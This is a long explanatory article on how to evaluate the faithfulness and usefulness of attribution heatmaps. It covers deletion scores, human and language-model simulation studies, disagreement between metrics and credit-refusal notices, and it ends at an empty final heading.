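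These checks are less independent than they look, because the number of pixels needed to change a prediction is another removal score, and the three replacements in the ConvNeXt comparison are the kinds used to train Ra-NEM. The weight test shows only that the maps depend on the classifier. Wang and Wang, cited by Cai and colleagues, showed that optimising a removal score can produce a removal order that changes the output as much as possible without describing how the model behaves.

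A single ranking may also be unable to give the best selection at every size, which is the aim of the training. Suppose that one input alone gives an output of 0.4, while two others give nothing separately but 0.9 together. The best single input is then not part of the best pair, so no ranking can be right for both. Møller and colleagues' guarantee of finding the best selection at every size assumes that such cases don't occur, which they acknowledge is arguably unrealistic for many real models. They also point out that anyone who draws a single heatmap makes the same assumption. Ra-NEM's scores give only an order, so a developer can't use them to work out how much of the output came from the timestamp.

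When an attribution method is trained on a removal score, its attributions depend on the replacement used in training. If a program learned to minimise the tumour classifier's deletion score with blurring, it could do no better than A's order, which puts the lesion first and the timestamp third. That order would get the best possible score on the program's own test, but a developer who relied on it would probably overlook the timestamp. Testing the same order with zeros would reveal the problem, because the output would stay at 0.8 after the lesion was removed, whereas removing the timestamp first would lower it to 0.3.

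## Testing whether attributions help someone predict the model

An evaluator can also show a person an attribution and ask them to predict the model's output. Running the model shows whether the prediction was right, so nobody has to know which inputs are relevant. If the test uses ordinary inputs, the evaluator doesn't need a replacement value either.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees that output, then predicts the output for an altered input.

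A typical study has five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs and record its outputs. For counterfactual simulation, also alter the inputs and record the new outputs.
2. Assign participants at random to a group that will see attributions or a control group that won't.
3. Show both groups some inputs with the model's outputs, so that they can learn how it behaves. Only the first group also sees the attributions.
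4. Ask everyone to predict the outputs for inputs they haven't seen before.
5. Subtract the control group's accuracy from the other group's accuracy.

The control group matters because people can often predict a model's outputs without seeing attributions. If a classifier of cats and dogs is right 90% of the time, a participant who names the animal in each image will predict about 90% of its outputs.

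Suppose the tumour classifier reports a tumour when its score is at least 0.5. Two readers know that the full scan scores 0.8. To predict the score after the evaluator removes part of the scan, they subtract that part's attribution scores from 0.8.

| Removed | Actual result | Reader of A expects | Reader of B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 0.3, no tumour | 0.7, tumour | 0.3, no tumour |
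| First patch | 0.8, tumour | 0.4, no tumour | 0.65, tumour |
| Second patch | 0.8, tumour | 0.5, tumour | 0.65, tumour |
| Both patches | 0.5, tumour | 0.1, no tumour | 0.5, tumour |

The reader of A wrongly expects the diagnosis to stay the same when the evaluator removes the timestamp, and gets only one of the four cases right. The reader of B gets all four right, although B overstates the effect of removing a single patch. A doctor with no attribution would probably assume that the lesion matters and the timestamp doesn't, and so would make the same mistakes as the reader of A when the evaluator removes the timestamp or the whole lesion.

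Forward simulation on the original scan couldn't distinguish A from B. The scores in both lists add up to 0.8, so a reader who knows that an empty input scores 0 can predict the output perfectly by summing either list. The same is true of any attribution that satisfies completeness, if participants see the numbers and know the output for the reference input. Even a heatmap without numbers can reveal the predicted class, for instance if red always marks evidence for a tumour and blue evidence against it.

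### Preventing easy answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) showed participants attributions during training but hid them during the test, so that participants could not read the answer off the explanation. They give the extreme example of an attribution method that only encodes the classifier's prediction. Participants who saw its maps during the test could score perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

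Hiding the attributions also makes the test harder because participants have to work out a general rule from attributions of earlier inputs, remember it and apply it to new ones. An attribution can describe one prediction faithfully without helping anyone learn such a rule. Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the training examples during the test so that memory would matter less.

The evaluator also has to keep participants from solving the task themselves. One solution is to include as many wrong model predictions as right ones, so that someone who always gives the correct answer predicts the model only half the time. Colin and colleagues did this in two of their three tasks, and never showed participants the correct labels. Another is to choose a task people know nothing about.

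Each participant should belong to only one group. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier design in which the same people saw the same inputs first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone could have improved their predictions. A heatmap might also help simply by making people look at the pictures for longer. An evaluator can check for this by showing a third group heatmaps made without the model.

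### How correct an attribution has to be

Baer and colleagues invented both the data and the classifier so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each input was a random walk of 200 points with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, added anywhere along it. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could hardly tell which one mattered without the heatmap. The heatmap showed them where to look but not which class to choose.

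The researchers made attributions less correct by a known amount by shifting the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. They added the same kind of noise and smoothing at every level so that the maps looked equally convincing. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and assigned each to one level of correctness. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it, and saw heatmaps in both phases. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

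| Correctness of the attributions | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants with 70% or 55% correct maps did significantly worse than those with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower in the 85% group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers chose the sample size assuming a standard deviation of 17.3 points, and scores in the fully correct group varied more than that, which made a small difference harder to detect.

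Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, but a steady decline that stops when people are guessing would look much the same. Their reason is that accuracy didn't fall much further between 70% and 55%, and they could rule out a further fall of ten points or more. Accuracy at 70% was already only 4.4 points above guessing, though, so it had hardly any room to fall. The losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points.

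Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% correct maps, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct maps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

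Even with fully correct maps, only 14 of 51 participants named the peaks or valleys that decided the class. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, and others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the classifier. Across all the groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and not the shape of the curve, writing for instance that the AI focused on the "hot areas".

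People's impressions were a poor guide to how well they predicted the AI. Of those shown fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% of the two groups whose predictions were close to guessing. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the maps were fully correct (.28 to .43), and mostly did not correlate with it when the maps were not fully correct.

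To control correctness precisely, Baer and colleagues simulated both the model and the attributions. They fixed each curve's class when they generated it, then drew the heatmap from the known answer. Real attribution methods make other kinds of mistakes, such as scattering high scores over irrelevant inputs or missing one of several relevant regions. The simulated classifier was also always right, so a correct heatmap marked what was relevant to both the model and the task. The study therefore can't show how people respond to an attribution like B, which correctly marks something a doctor would reject.

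Because every group saw some kind of heatmap, we can't tell whether the 70% maps were useless or drew attention away from the feature. It is also unclear what score a map with 85% overlap would get on a removal test. But the study does show how insensitive this kind of evaluation can be. With about 50 people per group, it couldn't settle whether a 15-point difference in correctness mattered, and two attribution methods for a real model might differ by less.

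### Learning a classifier's habits from heatmaps

Colin and colleagues had earlier used real classifiers and attribution methods. They collected data from 1,150 people online and, after excluding uncooperative participants, analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, as in the LIME study. In the second, a classifier distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which most people can't do. In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would be wrong.

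Each participant went through three rounds, each with five training pictures and seven test pictures. Some saw no heatmaps, some saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods, and some saw a control heatmap that marked whatever stood out in the picture. A group's Utility is its accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps, so a value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. With Grad-CAM, for example, participants predicted the husky classifier's output correctly 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% without heatmaps, which gives a Utility of 1.34.

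| Participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, and gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes. An evaluator who had tested only one of these tasks could have reached very different conclusions about attributions in general, depending on the task.

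The control heatmap shows that a coloured picture alone isn't enough to help people predict the model. But it is a weak control for the husky task, because it probably marked the animals, while the classifier used the background. As in the LIME study, maps that always highlighted the background might have helped just as much as the real attributions.

Baer and colleagues describe the participants in this study as predicting from the explanations alone, but Colin and colleagues showed no explanations during the test. Participants had to rely on what they had learned from earlier heatmaps. This matters when comparing the results with those from the study with artificial curves, where people had a heatmap to guide each test prediction.

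Colin and colleagues also compared Utility with deletion scores. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues conclude that current measures of faithfulness predict usefulness poorly, and that focusing on them may even make methods less useful. The second conclusion is hard to support with only six methods per task, especially since deletion scores depend on the replacement value. But the results are a reason not to assume that the method with the best deletion score will help people most.

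The researchers think the fox result arose because an attribution shows which part of an image the classifier uses but not which property of that part matters. If a heatmap marks a fox's ears, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their length, colour or shape. By their measure, the highlighted regions of the two classes looked very similar in the fox task for every method. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it. If it is right, a perfectly faithful attribution can fail a simulation test, so a low Utility isn't evidence that the attribution is wrong.

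### Judging whether the model is right

Nguyen and colleagues instead showed people a picture, the classifier's answer and its confidence, and asked them to decide whether the answer was correct. They scored these decisions against the correct label rather than the model's output, so the evaluator needs to know the labels but still doesn't need to know which pixels are relevant. The result is human-AI team accuracy, the share of cases in which the person correctly accepts or rejects the model's answer.

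The researchers analysed results from 320 lay users. About half judged everyday ImageNet pictures, and the others judged breeds of dog. Besides the confidence, some users saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the model's confidence. Others saw a control heatmap from a program that finds the main object without using the classifier. Instead of a heatmap, another group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class most similar to the input, as measured by the network's internal features. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

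| Users saw the confidence and | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Control heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the training pictures than with Grad-CAM or the control heatmap, but Nguyen and colleagues report no significant difference between the training pictures and Extremal Perturbation. With dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the training pictures or Extremal Perturbation than with the model's confidence alone. Heatmaps often marked a broad part of the dog's body, and the training pictures often showed a nearly identical breed, so neither helped a layperson notice a mistake.

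These figures come from a deliberately difficult set of pictures. The classifier was right about only a third of them, and another third contained small alterations designed to fool it. Someone who rejected every answer would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dog breeds. Users of the control heatmap tended to reject more answers than other participants, which helped them on the classifier's mistakes. An explanation can therefore raise team accuracy on such a set just by making people more suspicious of the classifier.

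The researchers also estimated team accuracy on unaltered pictures in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a program that accepted the classifier's answer whenever its confidence passed a threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a heatmap did about 6 to 8 points better than the program. This range includes the control heatmap, so the benefit didn't require a heatmap that depended on the classifier. On dog breeds, people shown heatmaps did worse than the program's 81.1%, while people shown similar training pictures reached 82.9%.

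The heatmaps' overlap with boxes drawn around the objects was a poor predictor of how well people did. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with team accuracy was .22 for intersection over union, .21 for the pointing game and .15 for a pass-or-fail version of the overlap score. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, all the correlations were between −.12 and .07. Many people could recognise the object themselves, so they made the right decision even when the heatmap missed it. The researchers calculated these correlations only for pictures the classifier had labelled correctly, so they don't show whether a well-placed heatmap helps people catch the classifier's mistakes.

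Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw similar training pictures averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%. The groups are too small to measure the difference precisely, but the results give no sign that expertise makes heatmaps more useful than examples.

Team accuracy measures an explanation's usefulness rather than its faithfulness to the model. For example, seeing similar training images helped people check the classifier's answer on ImageNet, but those images don't show which parts of the input the classifier used.

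### Training a student model

Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task with human participants costs only about $50. But every new model or method requires new participants, so researchers have tried to replace people with programs. In one approach, a student model learns to imitate the model under study, called the teacher. If the attributions describe the teacher well, a student trained on both the teacher's outputs and the attributions should imitate the teacher better than one trained on the outputs alone. If the student gets the attributions only during training, it can't read answers off them during the test.

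Pruthi and colleagues (2022) tested attributions in this way on text classification. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, applied a similar idea to translation, where an attribution scores every pair of source and translated words. They took these scores from two teacher models, Marian-MT and the larger mBART, and combined them with the attention of student models, which they trained on 220,000 sentence pairs for each of three languages. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. The table shows the German-to-English results when they multiplied the student's attention by the scores.

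| Student received | Scores from Marian-MT | Scores from mBART |
|---|---|---|
| No attributions | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 32.2 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |

Value Zeroing blanks out the content that one token passes to the others and measures how much their internal representations change. The student's BLEU nearly doubled when it was given this method's scores from mBART. The experiment's design probably explains much of this suspiciously large gain. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the human translation to compute the scores, and they gave the scores to the student during the test as well as in training. Each map of scores had a column for every token of the human translation, so the student could have learned from it how long the answer was and which source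 words corresponded to each part.

The researchers call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods. That doesn't fully remove the problem, because some methods may reveal more of the answer than others. These BLEU scores also compare the student's translations with a human's, so a student could score higher without imitating the teacher any better.

The ranking partly depends on how well an attribution suits the student's design. Adding mBART's attention scores instead of multiplying by them lowered BLEU from 26.1 to 25.0, even though the scores were the same. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate network to reproduce each method's maps from the source and the translation. The more accurately this network could reproduce a method's maps, the more those maps helped the student. A faithful attribution may therefore rank low if its form is hard for the student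 to use.

### Using language models as participants

A language model can also take the participant's place by reading an explanation and predicting what another model will do. Hong and Roth did this with 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a passage, a question and another model's answer, then predicted how that model would answer a different question about the same passage. It made this prediction first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

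They compared attributions with explanations the models wrote themselves. Since the predictor reads text, they quoted the highest-scoring parts of the passage after a phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers the predictor got exactly right.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
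|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution: top sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution: top words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The step-by-step reasoning helped most, followed by the top sentence. Single words didn't help, probably because they gave too little context. Rewording the attribution into more fluent text, which was meant to keep the same evidence, added little to the predictor's accuracy. A simulation score therefore depends on both what an attribution contains and how the evaluator presents it.

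A higher score also doesn't prove that an explanation describes a particular model. In one example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the predictor correctly expected the model not to give a founding date for the latter. But this observation would help predict any model that read the passage carefully. To measure this effect, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict the others. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models, so about three-quarters of the gain had little to do with Llama in particular. The same control would be useful when testing attributions.

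In a second test, they trained student models with the explanations. Only the step-by-step reasoning consistently helped the students. For the attributions, the gains in the two tests were weakly or negatively correlated, so an attribution can seem useful when a program reads it once but not when a program is trained on it.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models can do well on such tests without relying much on the explanations. Their simulators predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as ones that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score .5. Yet simulators given only a task description and the class names scored above .7 on several datasets. That score requires matching at least 40% of the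 classifier's mistakes, which the simulators may have done because they misread the same ambiguous texts as the classifier.

Adding explanations changed few predictions. With the main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, LIME attributions improved predictions by a small but statistically significant amount over the same examples without attributions. On one collection of film reviews, the simulators gave the true label almost every time, whatever the prompt contained, although half of the classifier's answers were wrong. Telling the simulator explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

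One remedy is to hide the meaning of the classes by calling them "Class_0" and "Class_1", but an explanation can still give it away. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with explanations that describe a prediction through broader concepts rather than individual words. They added a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted class, for instance by linking Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It beat every real method because it revealed what the labels meant to the simulator. An attribution could have the same effect by highlighting "surgery" and "incision" in every example of Class_0, even if the classifier had relied on other words.

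Poché and colleagues don't claim that the simulators ignored the explanations altogether. Three of the four showed small gains that the other, Llama-3.1-8B, didn't share. All four had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. A more capable model might make better use of an attribution, but it would probably also be better at solving the task without one.

They recommend using several simulators, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, including as a control an explanation that only leaks the labels, and testing more cases where the model is wrong. Testing more of these errors would help with the tumour classifier. A simulator with some medical knowledge will predict a tumour whenever a scan shows a lesion, whichever attribution it is given, and it will usually be right on ordinary scans, where the lesion and the timestamp appear together. The evaluator should therefore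 include scans with a lesion but no timestamp, which score 0.3, and scans with a timestamp but no lesion, which score 0.5. A simulator that relies on medical knowledge or on attribution A will get both kinds wrong, while one that uses attribution B can get them right.

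## Choosing an evaluation when the results disagree

Evaluators who run several faithfulness tests on the same attributions often get conflicting results. For the tumour classifier, attribution B easily beat A on the deletion test when the evaluator replaced the removed inputs with zeros, but A narrowly won when the evaluator blurred them instead. Before choosing between such results, an evaluator needs to know whether one of the tests works badly or the two test different claims.

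### Testing the scores themselves

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychometrics, the study of whether psychological tests give consistent results. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods, and measured how well the examiners agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If every image gives the same ranking, α is 1. If the rankings are random, α is about 0. Suppose a score compares two attribution methods on 100 scans. If it favours the same method on 90 of them, α is about 0.64. If it favours each method on 50, α is about 0, yet one method can still have a clearly better average because its wins are larger. As Tomsett and colleagues point out, a low α means that nobody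 can predict how the score will rank the methods on the next image.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics" found that faithfulness scores can be unreliable enough to make published rankings of attribution methods untrustworthy. It also found that different scores seem to measure different things. According to Gevaert and colleagues, the results depended heavily on details such as whether pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise, and whether the most or least important pixels were replaced first. They repeated the analysis with 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets and also concluded that the scores seem to measure different things. Results from one dataset did not necessarily hold on another.

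*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a valid measure. For example, a score that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would have an α of 1 without measuring their quality. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the classifier is trained to make benchmarks more consistent. This may help someone comparing attribution methods in general, but a developer who needs to explain an existing classifier can't replace it with one that is easier to test.

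Another approach is to test a score on cases where the right answer is already known. Chan and colleagues, cited by Shanklin and colleagues, compared scores by how often they ranked faithful explanations above random ones. The hand-built network in *AttributionLab* served a similar purpose.

### Agreement on scanned documents

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine faithfulness scores rank attribution methods similarly on models that process scanned documents. The models classified pages, labelled the words on forms and receipts, or answered questions about a page. The researchers applied 13 attribution methods to four models and eight datasets, ranked the methods by each score, and computed the Spearman correlations between the rankings.

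Five of the nine scores, including AOPC and sufficiency, correlated strongly with each other. Sensitivity-N, which compares the total attribution of random groups of inputs with the change in output when they are removed, correlated moderately with other scores, at about 0.5 to 0.65. A score called monotonicity correlation correlated only weakly, and with only one other score. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the rest.

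Monotonicity is 1 if the output keeps moving in one direction as the evaluator alters inputs in the attribution's order, and 0 otherwise. It was usually 0 on these models, because a little noise in the output is enough to break the pattern. On the tumour classifier it would always be 1, because removing an input never raises the output, whatever the order. In both cases, it does little to distinguish good attributions from bad ones. Infidelity was almost the same for every method except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues therefore consider both scores unsuitable for these models.

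The other five agreed strongly, but they all removed the same groups of words and patches of the page and used the same replacement values, so a poor replacement could have skewed all five results at once. The attribution methods that work by removing inputs also used these values. This may have given occlusion, which came first on faithfulness, an advantage like the one RISE had on the deletion test.

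### Three choices in every score

Shanklin and colleagues analyse faithfulness scores by the choices an evaluator makes in defining them:

- The comparisons: which altered inputs x′ the evaluator compares with the original input x.
- The assessment: which response from the model counts in the attribution's favour.
- The aggregation: how the evaluator combines the assessments into one number.

The evaluator must choose the comparisons before seeing the model's outputs for them. Otherwise, the evaluator could pick only those that make an attribution look good.

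For infidelity, each x′ is a randomly altered copy of x. The assessment is the squared difference between the change in output that the attribution implies and the actual change, negated so that higher is better. The aggregation is the mean. Other scores fit the same scheme.

| Score | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random alterations | output changes by the amount implied | mean |
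| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of inputs replaced | output falls more for groups with higher total scores | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | top k inputs removed | output falls | none needed |
| AOPC | more and more of the top inputs removed | output falls | mean |
| Sufficiency | only the top k inputs kept | output stays high | none needed |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in their comparisons. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation differ in all three choices, so multiplying every attribution score by ten would change infidelity but not the correlation. The scheme doesn't cover retraining tests such as ROAR, because those change the model as well as the input.

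An example from Shanklin and colleagues' appendix shows how infidelity and comprehensiveness can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders. A model outputs 20 when all four of its inputs are present. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Removing the first two together lowers it by 14, and removing the last two together lowers it by 19. The evaluator uses single removals for infidelity and k = 2 for comprehensiveness.

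| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 14 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing each input alone, so its infidelity is zero. But the last two inputs are largely interchangeable, like the lesion patches in the tumour classifier, and the model needs at least one of them. The second attribution ranks these two highest, so it scores higher on comprehensiveness.

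Both calculations are correct, but the infidelity test never removed two inputs together. If the evaluator added a removal of the last two inputs together, both attributions would have an infidelity of 51.2. For that removal, the first attribution implies a fall of 3 and the second a fall of 7, while the actual fall is 19.

### Different claims or bad measurements

Faithfulness scores might disagree because researchers have different ideas of what faithfulness is, because they share an idea but define it precisely in different ways, or because some scores measure the same quantity badly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores they analysed share the idea that an explanation's claims about the model's behaviour should be accurate. But people can read a list of attributions as a prediction of how much each input matters, as a ranking, or as a selection of the most important inputs. Faithfulness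 alone doesn't determine which reading is right, so the evaluator has to justify one based on how people will use the explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues also argue that bad measurement is not the main cause of the disagreement, because their scheme reproduces each score's ranking exactly and the quantities still differ. This shows that the scores compute different things, but not that the differences are harmless. Waist size and body weight are different quantities too, and a doctor can still ask which is the better measure of obesity. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the replacement value, can be either part of the claim or a source of error.

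Their scheme suggests another reason for infidelity's poor result on scanned documents. Saifullah and colleagues used the "noisy baseline" version, which replaces the whole input with random noise around zero, as Gevaert and colleagues describe it. Each comparison then tests roughly whether the attribution scores add up to the right total. Attributions A and B both add up to 0.8, so this version could barely distinguish them, although infidelity with partial removals clearly did. This can't fully explain the near-identical results, since plain gradients don't have to add up to the output. But the benchmark is therefore evidence against one choice of comparisons rather than against infidelity in general.

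Monotonicity on those models is a clearer case of bad measurement, because minor noise made most of its values 0 and the attribution methods scored almost the same on it. In less obvious cases, an evaluator can keep the claim fixed and repeat the test with new random removals, other inputs, or another replacement that also removes the evidence. If the ranking changes, the measurement is probably at fault. If the scores are each stable but still disagree, they probably test different claims.

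### Explaining a refusal of credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to the notices that American lenders must send to refused applicants. According to the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and lenders may not leave out a principal reason. A notice that a loan officer would find plausible is therefore not enough. The law is meant partly to discourage discrimination, and a plausible notice could give an innocent reason when the model had used a protected characteristic. The law is also meant to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

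Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. They group related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compare the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. Shapley values divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct this method as a faithfulness score. They replace random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and correlate the fall in score with the fraction of the listed factors that each group contains. With suitable weights on the groups, this ranks notices in the same order as the bank's method.

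The choice of reference depends partly on the legal setting. A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approved it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference that only just qualifies. Suppose the model's score for the risk of default rises by 0.05 for each extra percentage point of available credit that an applicant uses, and by 0.2 for each year less of credit history. An applicant uses 90% of their credit and has a two-year history.

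| Reference profile | Share for credit use | Share for short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just qualifies: 60% use, 3 years | 1.5 | 0.2 | credit use |
| Strong applicant: 50% use, 15 years | 2.0 | 2.6 | short history |

The applicant can learn from the first notice what to change to qualify, but the second leads them to wait for years. The bank's researchers discuss several references, including one on the boundary between approval and refusal, but their example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

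The rules support comparing an applicant with borderline applicants less firmly than the law's purpose does. They give two methods as examples but don't require any particular method. One compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, which fits Shanklin and colleagues' argument, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

The setting doesn't determine how to divide the attribution between factors that work together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score only when both are present. Missed payments add 3, and recent applications for credit add 2.5.

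| Factor | Shapley share | Fall if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gave the two reasons with the largest Shapley shares would name missed payments and recent applications. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help most. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would put credit use first. But if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so this ranking would leave both out of the notice.

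The best notice also depends on how many factors the applicant can correct. Correcting both factors in the Shapley notice lowers the score by 5.5, while correcting the two with the largest individual effects lowers it by 4. Correcting high credit use and missed payments would lower it by 7, but those aren't the top two factors in either ranking. A lender must therefore decide what the notice should help an applicant do before anyone can test whether it lists the right reasons. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open, and they don't examine whether the law supports the assessment and aggregation in the bank's method.

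### A procedure for choosing

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature, the reference, and how the method removes or samples inputs. It also covers the method's mathematical guarantees, its approximation error, the result of a weight or label test, and known weaknesses. The checklist includes at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, meaning how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly.

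These details make a result easier to reproduce, but they don't determine which test to run. If researchers need only report "at least one" measure of faithfulness, they can choose the most favourable when scores disagree. In one of Sarpong and Commey's illustrations, a credit model's attributions have an infidelity of 0.012, but a reader can't tell whether that is good without the infidelity of random scores on the same model. The following procedure uses the checklist but starts with the decision that the evaluation should inform.

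1. State the claim under test. "The attribution is faithful" is too vague. "Without the timestamp, the output would fall by about 0.5" can be tested. Name the output too, since an input can raise the raw score for a class while lowering its probability.
2. List what is known about the relevant inputs, and how it is known. A radiologist's outline shows what is relevant to the task. To know what is relevant to the model, someone must have run an experiment or built the model by hand.
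3. Choose tests that match the claim and whose requirements can be met.
4. Add controls, such as a random ranking, a map made without the model, or the removal of an equally large area elsewhere.
5. Fix the settings before looking at the results. They include the inputs to test, the replacement values, the number of removals, and how large an effect would change the decision.
6. Report every test that was run, including those that disagree.

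For the third step, these are common claims and the tests that fit them.

| Claim | Test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the top-ranked inputs | Comprehensiveness or deletion | A replacement that removes the evidence |
| The top-ranked inputs are enough | Sufficiency or insertion | A replacement that adds no evidence |
| The scores give the size of each effect | Infidelity with groups of inputs removed | Scores in the same units as the output |
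| The method would find a mark of this kind | Inserted feature | Training data and a new model that must use the mark |
| People can predict the model from the attribution | Forward simulation | Participants who can't easily guess the output |

Saifullah and colleagues chose their replacement values without using the attributions. They replaced random parts of the test documents, between 10% and 80% at a time, and kept the replacements that lowered the models' performance least. They reasoned that all the replacements remove information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from the inputs being unfamiliar to the models. This prevents an evaluator from choosing a replacement to favour one attribution method. But a replacement that leaves the evidence readable also lowers performance very little, so an evaluator following this rule could have chosen the blur that failed to hide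 the timestamp. An evaluator should also look at some altered inputs to make sure the evidence is gone.

For the last step, Sarpong and Commey's advice on disagreement between attribution methods also applies to faithfulness scores. They first check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare the references, and then measure the approximation error. They report a real disagreement only if these match. An evaluator with two conflicting faithfulness scores can make the same checks and then use the three choices to find where the scores differ.

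### When a hospital suspects the timestamp

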